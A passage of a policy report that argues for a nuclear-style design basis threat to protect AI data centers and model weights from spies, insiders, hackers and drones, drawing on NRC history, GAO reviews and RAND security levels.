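|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Log him at SL2, search for his device at SL3, supervise him at SL5 | Which level the site should meet |
| SL5 draft | Escort him, keep two authorized people present, log his actions | Whether private vetting can keep spies out of the top tier |
| Controls | Make the network and servers reject his device | How many people are helping him |
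| Losses first | Make his visits rare and leave him nothing to take | How far to trust the staff who remain |
| DBT | Prove that the site can stop him and a stated number of accomplices | Whether the government chose the right number |

The number of accomplices makes a large difference. Suppose a site has 40 custodians, two of whom also work for the foreign service, and a manager picks two at random to accompany each repair. There are 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and only one consists of both spies. The technician therefore has a one in 780 chance of working without an honest witness on any single visit. If he comes 300 times a year, the chance of this happening at least once is about 32 percent.

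If the intelligence service had recruited two custodians, the operator could send three each time and at least one would always be honest. If it had recruited three, all three custodians on a team could be dishonest. The operator can't work out how many recruits to plan for by studying losses or a catalogue of controls, and it probably can't find out how many of its staff are spies. Someone has to choose a number, and a DBT makes the government choose it.

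The other approaches would still make it much easier for a site to meet its DBT. If the operator follows Comer and Young and cuts the technician's visits from 300 a year to 12, the annual chance falls from 32 percent to about 1.5 percent, with no extra custodians. Network controls would protect the site even on the day when both spies were on duty, as long as the three of them could not get around those controls.

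### Objections to naming an attacker

Attackers can choose a method that the defenders did not expect. If a DBT describes intruders who steal passwords, an intruder can tamper with the hardware instead. RAND adds that some states have used entirely new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, so even a careful list of attacks will miss some.

This is a good reason not to write a DBT as a list of methods. The reactor DBT mostly describes attackers' abilities, and mock attackers can study the plant and choose their route. A DBT for AI could specify the number of skilled people, their budget and their time, and let the testers decide how to use them. That would not cover an attacker who responded by sending twice as many people. None of the alternatives fully solves this either, although a design with no outside connection gives the extra hackers less to attack.

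A description can also become outdated. The NRC took almost twenty months to issue new orders after September 11, and intruders' abilities may now change faster than that. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI makes it easier to develop attacks on undiscovered flaws, and that AI agents can carry out attacks without human help. A small criminal group with such agents may be able to do what once required a large staff.

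RAND's security levels could also go out of date. Their feasibility scores reflect what experts thought in 2024, and RAND cautions that some could change substantially. The attacker classes should last longer than the scores because RAND measures an operation by the equivalent human effort. If AI agents let ten criminals do the work of a hundred experts, RAND can move them up a class, though it would still have to revise the list of defenses. A DBT could use the same comparison, and reviewing it every 12 to 18 months, as the IAEA suggests, would catch much of the change.

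Changes to the DBT are harder to accommodate in buildings than in paperwork. Thiergart and colleagues point out that labs must plan construction and chips years ahead, so a site designed for the DBT of 2026 might open under the DBT of 2029. The government would have to tell operators roughly how it expected the threat to change, or accept that every new site would need exemptions. Designs that remove a danger altogether, as Comer and Young recommend, should stay adequate for longer than designs that only just stop the current attacker.

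The objection that a DBT becomes a ceiling is harder to answer. Once an operator can show that it would stop the attacker described in the DBT, any further spending on security is optional. The law even encourages operators to stop there, since a DBT is partly meant to define where their duty ends. A set of security levels at least shows what the next level would involve, though a company that has chosen SL3 has no obligation to move up to SL4.

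A regulator could soften the effect by measuring how narrowly a site succeeds. If the defenders cut off a simulated thief after 95 percent of the model has been copied, the site has met the standard but has almost no margin. The regulator could also require inexpensive precautions against stronger attackers without making operators responsible for defeating them. These changes would probably help, but operators would still design mainly for the attacker in the rule, because that is the attacker they can be fined for failing to stop.

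Part of a reactor DBT is also secret, so outsiders cannot challenge it as they can RAND's levels. RAND's own experts, for example, argued that some measures were useless or belonged two levels lower. If an AI DBT had a similar secret part, the industry's powerful lobbyists would have every reason to push for a weaker assumed attacker there, because nobody outside would notice.

A government could publish the general class of attacker and keep secret only the numbers that need protection, such as how many corrupt insiders a site prepares for. It might announce, for instance, that the largest clusters must withstand OC4 operations. The public would then notice a reduction to OC3, and researchers could debate whether OC4 was enough. A smaller cut, such as from three corrupt insiders to two, would remain hidden, so someone outside the regulator with a clearance would have to check for such changes.

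Comer and Young raise the deepest objection, that starting with the threat is a tactic rather than a strategy. An engineer given a description of an attacker will naturally add defenses against that attacker to the existing data center. Nobody may think to ask why the building needs an internet connection, or why so many people have keys. By the time mock attackers test the defenses, those choices are expensive to reverse.

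A government can avoid this by asking the operator to identify the losses first, remove as many ways of causing them as its business allows, and only then test what remains against the DBT. The NRC's proposed relief for reactors with no achievable target sets moves in that direction, though it still relies on the DBT. An AI company that wanted similar relief for a sealed, thinly staffed building would also have to say which attackers could not get in.

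## Who would define the threat

A government would have to decide which agency writes the DBT for AI clusters. That agency would need legal authority over the sites, because operators could otherwise ignore its threat statement. It would need classified intelligence about likely attackers and enough technical knowledge to understand what they could do inside a cluster. It would also need some independence from the companies that pay for security, since almost every ability it adds to the DBT's description of the attacker would cost them money.

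An agency can get intelligence from the CIA or the NSA and hire engineers, but only Congress can give it authority over private buildings. Independence from industry is hard to regain once lost. The NRC has had authority over private facilities for half a century and has still struggled to stay independent.

### How the NRC chooses the attacker

The NRC's threat assessment staff read reports and secure databases from the intelligence agencies, because the NRC gathers no intelligence itself. They normally report to the five commissioners twice a year with any changes they recommend. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this process worked when the NRC strengthened the DBT in April 2003. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), GAO called the process generally logical and well defined but found problems in its later stages.

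The staff screen each possible weapon or tactic twice. They first discard those already in the DBT and those that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they ask who has used the weapon or tactic, where, how often and against what kind of target. A weapon common in civil wars counts for less than one that has turned up in North America, because attackers in a stable country would have more trouble obtaining and hiding it.

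In 2003 the staff excluded infiltration by air because terrorists had seldom used it against fixed sites. They also considered a larger attacking force than the one they proposed, but reasoned that authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it attacked. Intelligence officials did not contradict these judgments when GAO asked, though they stressed how little anyone knew about threats to nuclear plants.

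This screening would need to change for AI. Counting past attacks works tolerably well for truck bombs, because they are always noticed, but it misses cases where a foreign intelligence service copies model weights undetected. An agency that relied on frequency would therefore underestimate the attackers that matter most.

Next, the NRC asks those affected to comment on a draft. In January 2003 it sent one to the plants' owners, the Nuclear Energy Institute, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. Because the details are Safeguards Information, only people authorized to see them could comment. The staff then sent a final draft to the commissioners, who also heard directly from intelligence agencies before deciding by majority vote.

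The commissioners voted on the public regulation separately. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) shows that four of the five approved it, while Gregory Jaczko approved part and disapproved part.

### What changed after the industry objected

GAO compared the January draft, the staff's final draft and the version the commissioners approved in April 2003. It could describe the changes publicly only in general terms.

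| Feature | The industry's objection | The staff's final draft | The commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such large bombs were unlikely, police would probably detect one, and some sites lacked land for barriers | Reduced it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the staff's size |
| Weapons | One would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and others cost too much to defend against | Dropped several | Removed two more |
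| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Kept it, but let plants reduce the likelihood through screening and monitoring of employees |
| Weight each attacker carries | None reported by GAO | Set a limit based on the need to move quickly | Lowered the limit |

The industry had reason to complain about cost. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterward. For the 65 sites then operating, the initial cost would total $65 million to $455 million. By its own count, the industry had spent a little over $1.2 billion on all security improvements since September 11.

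NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed the draft after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable, not because the industry objected. GAO replied that the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. For example, the staff explained the smaller vehicle bomb by noting that terrorists had rarely used larger ones, but that was presumably just as true in January, when the staff proposed the larger size.

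GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence. Brian went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that GAO's review detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. Her organization, the Project on Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that had been making this complaint for three years. The review does not quite prove inappropriate influence, because the staff rejected some of the industry's objections, including those to the violent insider, and a good argument from a plant owner can be a legitimate reason to change a draft. But the same people judged the intelligence and heard the industry's complaints, so nobody outside could tell whether they had been persuaded or pressured.

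The commissioners' decision to remove two weapons is harder to justify. According to the staff, one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the document recording their decision. One commissioner wrote that the weapons were those of an "enemy of the United States", which reactor owners need not defend against. Another accepted that the threat had grown but wanted to know whether a private guard force could reasonably counter it. A third would have kept both weapons and told GAO that he thought defending against one of them was affordable.

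By the NRC's own account, cost should not have influenced how it defined the threat. The draft of the 2007 rule in the NRC's voting record states that the agency may not legally consider costs when deciding what level of protection is adequate. The same draft allows it to consider the relative costs of different ways of meeting the rule, as described in the protected documents and guidance. Outsiders cannot read those documents to check that costs have affected only the ways of meeting the rule and not the definition of the attacker.

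GAO recommended that a different office handle the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding what a plant does not have to defend against. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It explained that in 2003 it had assessed intelligence and consulted the industry at the same time to move faster after September 11, and that it had since gone back to doing one after the other. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, who already explained their reasoning in their votes.

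GAO later closed both recommendations as implemented. The threat staff now give senior managers an initial assessment before comments come in, and other branches handle the comments, which is a real improvement. For the criteria, GAO relied on the 2007 rule, which clarified that the exemption for enemies of the United States covered attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. GAO had asked for a list of factors and how to weigh them, so it seems to have accepted less than it asked for.

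A reorganization in 2026 may have weakened the separation. The threat staff had belonged to the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which handled the NRC's dealings with the intelligence agencies. The NRC has moved that office's programs into the one that licenses reactors, in changes that began around July, judging by Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists sees the loss of the office as a return to complacency about terrorism. The move brings the staff who assess the threat closer to those who deal with reactor owners every day, though it does not show that the owners have gained influence over the assessment.

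### Energy's sites, federal buildings and the IAEA

The Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, writes a DBT for its own sites. GAO compared the department's 2004 DBT with the NRC's because some of the department's sites are also potential targets for radiological sabotage. The two agencies had used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups and the bombs they built, but the department's DBT included several weapons and other attacker capabilities that the NRC's did not. NRC staff had considered some of those weapons and then removed them while drafting. Adding them would have forced reactor owners to take substantial extra measures.

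Part of the difference probably comes from who pays. The Department of Energy protects its own property with public money, while the NRC imposes costs on private owners who can object. But the department has to fund defenses against whatever attacker it specifies, and it has no outside regulator to notice if it chooses one that costs less to defend against.

The Department of Energy specifies a still stronger attacker for sites that hold nuclear weapons or the material to make them, because a theft or detonation there would do far more harm. An AI authority could also scale its design basis threat to the harm that an attack on each site could cause.

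The Interagency Security Committee, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security, writes a DBT for civilian federal buildings. President Clinton created the committee after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The DBT describes events such as a vehicle bomb or an armed intruder, and agencies use it to assess their own buildings. A committee of the agencies that occupy a building decides which defenses to fund, and it may accept a risk instead of paying to reduce it.

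The arrangement lets one document serve thousands of buildings, from courthouses to small rural offices. An AI authority could copy the arrangement, but without the right to accept a risk. The agencies in a federal building would suffer much of the harm from a risk they accepted, whereas most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people who had no say in the decision.

The IAEA lets each government choose the authority that turns the threat assessment into a DBT, typically its nuclear regulator. The police, the military or the intelligence services are then responsible for countering any attackers' capability that the authority leaves out of the DBT.

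The NRC cannot give orders to any of those bodies. In 2003 its commissioners left defense against air attacks mainly to the federal government and told the staff to keep coordinating with other agencies. In the 2007 draft, the NRC refused to draw a fixed line between the operator's duties and the government's, because it wanted both to use whatever they had against any attack. That is sensible during an attack but less helpful for deciding, years earlier, who should buy the equipment. An AI authority could require its protected document to name the agency responsible for each threat the document leaves out. If it left out large explosive drones, for instance, the operator would know who was supposed to stop them.

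### The candidates for AI

No existing American body has everything the task requires.

| Candidate | Authority over private clusters | Intelligence | Knowledge of clusters | Distance from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Over chip exports, but not security at American sites | Mostly from other agencies | Strong | Weak, since it promotes American business |
| Energy | None beyond its own land and contracts | Strong | Strong | Weakening, as its laboratories become partners |
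| Homeland Security | Little | Moderate | Growing | Fair |
| NSA and the defense department | Through contracts only | Strongest | Strong on intrusions | Mixed, since the military is a customer |
| New regulator | Whatever Congress grants | From other agencies | It would have to recruit | Potentially the best |
| Industry body under federal supervision | Whatever Congress grants | Weak | Strongest | Weakest |

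The Commerce Department has the best claim on technical grounds. It includes NIST, which drafted the first federal analysis of AI data center security, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. NIST's guidance is voluntary unless another agency or a contract makes it compulsory. Mitch and colleagues would put the regulator for their strictest model in Commerce, but they assume Congress would pass a law to create it.

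Commerce also exists partly to help American companies sell more, which could conflict with regulating them. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* notes that Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. If Commerce wanted more American clusters built quickly, it would have a similar conflict when deciding how strong an attacker those clusters should have to defeat.

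The Department of Energy is the only candidate that has long written a DBT for its own high-consequence sites, and its laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. But *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how closely the laboratories now work with AI companies. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. CSIS warns that an intruder seeking commercial AI secrets in these shared systems could also learn about nuclear work. The department therefore has its own reasons to want AI companies well protected, but it would be judging its partners. If a company built on the department's land, the department could write security terms into the lease,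 but it has no such power over a cluster on private land.

The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would badly damage the country, but this role gives it little power to impose requirements. Its officials told GAO in the 2000s that nuclear power was one of the few sectors where the federal government could regulate security at the sites. Congress did let the department regulate security at chemical plants, but that authority lapsed in 2023.

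Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Under the plan in ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, one agency would take the lead, companies would have to report serious cyber incidents, and the intelligence agencies would estimate the risks to the sector and share what they lawfully could. CAISI and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would publish baseline security measures for AI data centers.

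The designation is not automatic. In 2024, President Biden's revised list left out both space systems and the bioeconomy, although CISA had proposed evaluating them. Officials reasoned that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI responds, largely correctly, that AI has no comparable regulator and that threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel in other sectors.

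Designation alone would produce a threat assessment but not a design basis threat. ARI also asks Congress to give the executive branch power to set security baselines.

The NSA knows more about foreign hacking than any civilian agency, and the defense department can require security from the companies it buys from. But a developer that disliked the terms could decline the contract or keep its military work in a separate, well-guarded building. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks. It might hesitate to describe a method it uses, even in a protected document, because hundreds of engineers would then build defenses against it. The agency should probably supply the threat assessment and leave someone else to write the DBT.

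Congress could give a new regulator whatever powers it chose, and the regulator could get its intelligence from other agencies, as the NRC does. But it would take years to set up. It would also oversee only a few very rich companies, and many of the people qualified to work for it would have come from those companies or hope to join them. Formal independence would not stop presidents from intervening either. The NRC is nominally independent, but it is rewriting its security rules on President Trump's orders.

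An industry body can write standards that have legal force, as one does for electricity. Under a 2005 law, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the standard itself.

In April 2013 gunmen damaged a large substation at Metcalf, California. FERC ordered a standard on physical security in March 2014 and approved one that November. It requires owners to identify their most critical substations, assess the threats to them and have an outsider review the work. But the owners decide which attackers to plan for, and under a DBT they would not. Companies that know how their clusters work could write good controls under a similar standard, but they have too much at stake to decide which attackers those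 controls should stop.

The best arrangement would probably have the intelligence agencies write the threat assessment and a regulator with power over the sites choose the DBT, with technical advice from NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories. A separate office would take written comments from the companies. If the regulator then weakened the attacker described in the DBT, it would have to record the reason in a document that congressional staff with clearances could read. Homeland Security could host such a regulator if Congress gave it the powers, and it has less reason than Commerce or Energy to keep the industry happy.

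A threat statement would also be useful before any law passed. The intelligence agencies could write one for companies to use voluntarily, and federal buyers could require it in contracts for the most sensitive work. The contract requirement would miss developers that sell little to the government, but issuing a draft early would give everyone practice with it.

### What Washington has assigned so far

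As of December 2026, no publicly known law or order had made anyone responsible for defining the threat. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in late September is voluntary and mostly concerns the behavior of their models. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to work on keeping their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An auditor could confirm both without checking whether a foreign intelligence service had copied a model's weights.

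On October 4 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies that would write a threat assessment. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The list includes nobody from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

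The force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the deadline is in early February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the force will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

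Those last words limit what it can achieve. Without a new law, Clayton could have the intelligence agencies assess who might attack AI clusters, and his report could propose sharing the result with operators. But existing authorities do not include a general power to make the owner of a private cluster be able to defeat a specified type of attacker, so a binding DBT would still depend on Congress.

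### Who may read the secret part

A reactor owner can limit the protected details to a fairly small group of security managers, guards and engineers. An AI operator would have to share them with more people, because the attacker's abilities affect the network, the chips, the building and the rules for staff. Security clearances generally go only to US citizens, and many researchers and engineers at AI companies are not citizens.

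Companies also need a clearance of their own before they can hold classified documents. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes aligning the agency's rules on these clearances with the program the government already uses for cleared contractors. AI companies could join the same program. Alternatively, Congress could create a category of unclassified but protected information, like Safeguards Information, which would let operators brief more people.

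A site's defenses can also reveal the threat it assumes. If the protected document assumes three corrupt custodians, an operator who wants at least one honest witness at every repair must send four, and anyone who sees the roster can infer the number three. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a 2-terabyte model sits behind a link of 6.2 megabits per second can calculate that copying it out would take about 30 days, and infer that the site allows itself that long to detect a theft. The operator can add a margin to obscure the figures, but it should assume that its own staff will guess some of them. The document should therefore protect the sources of the intelligence more strictly than the numbers derived from it.

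Secrecy also makes it harder to oversee whoever writes the DBT. GAO saw the NRC's DBT and produced a classified report alongside the public one, but the NRC had blacked out parts of some documents that contained other agencies' secrets, and one agency refused to release its text even to GAO. An AI law could avoid this by giving a named congressional committee and its auditors the right to see the full threat assessment, the DBT, and the reasons for any difference between the two.

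### Clusters outside the United States

American companies also run data centers abroad, including the Amazon sites that Iranian drones struck in March 2026. A US regulator could not inspect a building in the Gulf without the host government's consent. It also could not promise that the host's police and air defenses would deal with attackers beyond the DBT.

Nuclear exports offer a partial model. The NRC's export rules (10 CFR 110.44) require the receiving country to protect nuclear material about as well as the IAEA recommends, but they let that country define its own threat rather than applying the NRC's DBT to its reactors. The IAEA has no recommendations for AI clusters, so the US government would have to negotiate a common minimum with each host country or with a group of allies.

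The Commerce Department has some leverage because it can refuse to license exports of advanced chips. It could make security against a specified attacker a condition of the license, and refuse chips for expansion if the site later fell short. That leverage weakens once the operator has installed its chips and needs no more for a while.

A rule attached to the model might work better. Congress could bar American developers from placing protected weights at any site, anywhere in the world, that had not met the DBT, and punish violators in the United States. The rule would cover the weights that Washington most wants to protect, though not those of a foreign company training its own model abroad.

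Inspectors at an overseas site would need to know at least part of the secret DBT. Giving it to the host government would reveal some of what American intelligence believes about attackers, and the host's own intelligence service might be one of those attackers. The regulator could write a separate version for each country, with the most sensitive figures removed, and send American inspectors to check the site against those figures. If a host refused to admit the inspectors, the developer would have to keep its most valuable models somewhere else.

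## Whether attacks by foreign states can be included

Foreign intelligence services are probably the most likely thieves of model weights. But since 1967 the US government has exempted reactor owners from designing against attacks by the country's enemies. An AI regulator that copied this exemption carelessly could leave out the attackers it most needs to stop.

### The Florida reactors and the 1967 rule

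In early 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared that Cuba might bomb the plant. He worried less about 1967 than about 1970 to 2011, when the reactors would be running.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, approved a draft rule on enemy attack the day before the hearing board heard arguments over whether to admit Siegel. The board admitted him, then asked the commission whether enemy attack was a proper subject for the hearing. Six days later the commission told the board not to consider it. When Siegel tried to cross-examine witnesses about protection against enemy attack, the board upheld the objections.

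The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), adopted in September 1967, is usually called the enemy-of-the-state rule. It says that a reactor owner need not provide "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether "a foreign government or other person". The exemption expressly includes sabotage. The rule was still in force in December 2025, and the security changes that the NRC proposed in June 2026 mainly concern other parts of its regulations.

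Siegel, acting as his own lawyer, challenged both the rule and the construction permits. The D.C. Circuit's *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n & United States of Am* (1968), the decision of a federal appeals court, lists the commission's three reasons for leaving enemy attack out:

- Civilian companies could not accurately predict how an enemy would attack or design defenses against it.
- The country had always looked to the military for this defense, so all citizens shared the burden.
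- Much of the relevant information was secret, and it would be unwise to air the rest at public hearings.

The court upheld the rule and the permits. It found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that required the commission to consider enemy action. It also accepted the commission's view that civilian nuclear power could not develop if every applicant had to prove that its plant would be safe from foreign attack throughout its life. The judges wrote that Congress expected an applicant to guard against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984.

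The decision would help AI companies less than it might seem, because the rule covers attacks and destructive acts but does not mention theft or spying. The court also found that Congress wanted privately held nuclear materials protected from loss or diversion. Siegel's case was about bombs, so the judges did not have to consider theft by a foreign government. But they gave no reason to think that a company could stop guarding valuable material because a foreign government wanted it.

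### What private guards can reasonably defeat

When the NRC added a truck bomb to the DBT in 1994, the industry argued that the enemy-of-the-state rule excused it from building vehicle barriers. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's decision in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the NRC replied that building a barrier was far more practical than stopping a missile. The rule excused owners only from defenses that were the military's job.

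In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned this reasoning into a general test. It explained that the DBT represents the largest adversary against which the commission can reasonably expect private security forces to defend. The attackers' identity, sponsor and nationality do not matter. A team of foreign soldiers is therefore within the DBT if its size, weapons and skill do not exceed what the protected documents specify. A private group with a bomber aircraft would exceed the DBT. The commission added that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are different concepts, so strengthening the DBT does not automatically conflict with the 1967 rule.

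How much the NRC can reasonably expect of guards depends partly on which weapons the law lets them carry. They can generally get only the weapons available to civilians, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to specify an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. A 2005 law let the NRC authorize more sophisticated weapons, and it accepted that better-equipped guards might justify a stronger DBT later. The NRC declined to set detailed criteria because they would restrict its judgment.

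Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in court that the NRC had not adequately explained how it decided what guards could handle. It also argued that the word "reasonably" let cost limit the public's protection. The first argument has some merit, because a plant owner and a critic could both apply the test honestly and reach very different conclusions about which attackers guards could handle.

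Attack from the air was the hardest case. In about 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule, commenters asked for protection such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables built some distance from a plant to catch an aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left aircraft out of the DBT because active defense would need military weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles. A company would also need time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and a missile might hurt people nearby.

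But the NRC still required owners to prepare to limit the damage from an attack that they had no duty to stop. In February 2002 it had ordered them to plan how they would keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. Inspectors then found significant differences between plants, so the NRC wrote more guidance, and in June 2006 it ordered further measures.

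Public Citizen, a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and New York State challenged the omission. The Ninth Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority compared an airliner to a missile because a plane crash, unlike an attack by people who arrive in a truck, leaves guards with nobody to fight. It accepted that the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to prevent such attacks and on the owners' measures to limit the damage.

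Judge Sidney Thomas, who dissented on this point, accepted the private-guard-force test but doubted that the public was adequately protected. The NRC relied on its own studies of a few plants, which found that an aircraft strike was unlikely to both damage the core and cause a harmful release. The studies in the court record, some commissioned by the NRC, found that some plants might not withstand the impact of an airliner. According to one, even a light aircraft hitting a control building could cause a meltdown.

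The decision lets a regulator choose whether to include attacks by foreign states. The NRC never claimed that the law prevented it from including aircraft. The majority also noted that the extremely broad discretion the Siegel court had allowed would not apply today, because the NRC had adopted DBTs and Congress had told it to revise them. A regulator could probably no longer ignore sabotage by a foreign state just by citing the 1967 rule.

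### Hackers who work for a government

The NRC's regulation lists "a cyber attack" without an exception for hackers employed by a government. Since the agency does not consider who sponsors an attack, the DBT should cover a state's hackers whenever a plant can reasonably prepare for them. An owner accused of failing to stop foreign cyber sabotage might still invoke the enemy-of-the-state rule, so the boundary is less clear for hackers than for gunmen.

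The test is also hard to apply to hacking. The NRC's limit on what guards must defend against depended partly on which weapons they could not legally use, but a company may encrypt its files or disconnect its network as thoroughly as an army can. It lacks a spy agency's knowledge of the attacker and the authority to break into the attacker's computers. Money, skill and inconvenience limit most other defenses. If an AI regulator asked what a company could "reasonably" defeat, it would soon be arguing about cost, as Public Citizen feared.

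An exemption based on nationality would work even worse. Investigators may need months to identify an intruder, and sometimes they never do. An operator whose model was stolen could avoid blame by attributing the theft to a foreign state, and the regulator would have to prove otherwise. Defining the threat by the attacker's abilities avoids this problem because the operator's duty does not depend on who sent the intruder.

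### Remote espionage

The operator can provide most of the defense against spies who attack over the network. It can isolate the weights, encrypt them, let only tested software access them, and limit how fast data can leave. The government can intercept the spies' communications, warn the operator about a software flaw they plan to use, and shut down the servers they work from. It can also punish the country that sent the spies.

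Recent evidence supports including attacks by foreign states but does not show how often a good defense would stop them. Chinese hackers have stayed in American networks for long periods without being noticed, so the lack of any publicly confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025 is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

A regulator can require a company to stop a state operation with a specified number of specialists, budget and duration, without deciding whether the company could stop every operation a state might launch. A real operation might be larger, but the company would still be much harder to steal from.

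### Recruited and planted insiders

A bribed technician can do the same damage whether a rival company or a foreign government pays him, and the reactor DBT already includes insiders regardless of whom they work for. The operator can protect against insiders, whoever pays them, by reducing the number of people with access, requiring two or more of them to be present, and logging what they do.

A company may need the government's help to find out who is working for a foreign service, as the SL5 draft acknowledges. An employer cannot compare job applicants with intelligence files, follow a suspected recruiter or protect an employee's relatives abroad from threats.

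Vetting also affects whether the number of spies in the DBT is realistic. Suppose a site has 40 custodians, and the DBT assumes that at most two of them are spies. If each custodian has an independent 2 percent chance of working for a foreign service, the chance that the site has three or more spies is about 4.6 percent. If better vetting halves each custodian's chance to 1 percent, the chance of three or more falls to about 0.75 percent.

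The chances would not really be independent, because one spy can recruit another. The percentages are also invented, and the public evidence, mostly expert opinion, is little help in replacing them. Intelligence agencies presumably have better figures from decades of vetting people for secret work.

### Covert sabotage and raids

A foreign state that wanted to stop a training run would probably prefer to do it secretly. An armed attack on an American data center could start a war, while a corrupted checkpoint or a faulty cooling controller might pass for an accident. The operator is best placed to notice such sabotage because it knows how its machines normally behave. It can check saved models for unexplained changes, test replacement parts and keep backups of the models that intruders cannot reach. The government can trace a suspicious part through foreign suppliers and warn other sites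 that bought it.

An armed raid is less likely, but the nuclear DBT already describes the kind of team that would carry one out. Fences, barriers and guards can delay such a team no matter who sent it. Police or soldiers would have to defeat a larger team.

The 2013 shooting that damaged the Metcalf substation shows that attackers may not need to enter the computer hall. A DBT for sabotage would have to cover the electrical equipment outside, some of which may belong to the local utility. The AI company cannot put guards on the utility's land, so a regulator would have to give the utility a matching duty to protect its equipment.

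Past practice also suggests caution in labeling weapons as those of a foreign state. In 2003 one NRC commissioner rejected two weapons because they were those of "an enemy of the United States", though one of them had already turned up in caches inside the country. If an AI regulator excluded every tool that states use, it could exclude tools that criminals already have.

### Missiles and drones

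Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, so attacks by foreign states on such facilities are no longer hypothetical. Nobody could have expected Amazon to run an air defense system there, but it may have had some control over the damage done by its fire-suppression water. Smaller fire zones, or a system that releases less water onto electronics, might save equipment even when a drone hits.

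This supports the division of responsibility the NRC chose for aircraft. The government, or the host government overseas, is responsible for warning and air defense, while the operator must limit the damage. An operator can spread its equipment over several buildings, put walls around transformers, keep copies of its models elsewhere and stock spare parts. Suppose a site has 12 transformers, needs ten for full power and keeps two more as spares. After losing four, it could return to full power by installing the spares. After losing six, it would have only eight, including the spares, and would have to run at about 80 percent of full power until more arrived.

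The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about airliners applies less well to small drones. The majority noted that there are far fewer airplanes than trucks or boats, and that federal agencies monitor the airspace. Small drones are cheap and numerous, and an attacker can launch one from a nearby field. A company can also defend against them with nets or screens, without using military weapons. A regulator could therefore include a small drone with a stated explosive charge and leave out missiles and large military drones, as the specimen DBT does.

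In 2009 the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess whether their plants could avoid or reduce the effects of an airliner's impact, although aircraft remained outside the DBT. A similar rule for AI sites would be cheapest to follow before construction, when an architect can still move the generators away from the transformers.

The Gulf strikes are weaker evidence about training clusters. A cloud company can move many customers' work to other buildings, but there may be no other site able to take a training run that uses most of a cluster. Losing one building could therefore interrupt a training run for longer than the strikes interrupted cloud customers.

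### For and against including states

The main argument for including states is that they may steal model weights. Criminals may want the weights too, but a foreign government has more people, money and patience, and more to gain from a rival's best model. An operator could fully meet a DBT that covered only criminals and still lose its model to a serious intelligence operation.

Opponents reply that no company can match a state. Even if a site could stop the attacker described in the SL5 draft standard, a government could send more people. If the law required companies to defeat any state, every site would break it. The regulator would have to close them all or pretend that they complied, perhaps by weakening the attacker described in the protected documents. A requirement that no company can meet may produce less security than a modest one that inspectors can enforce.

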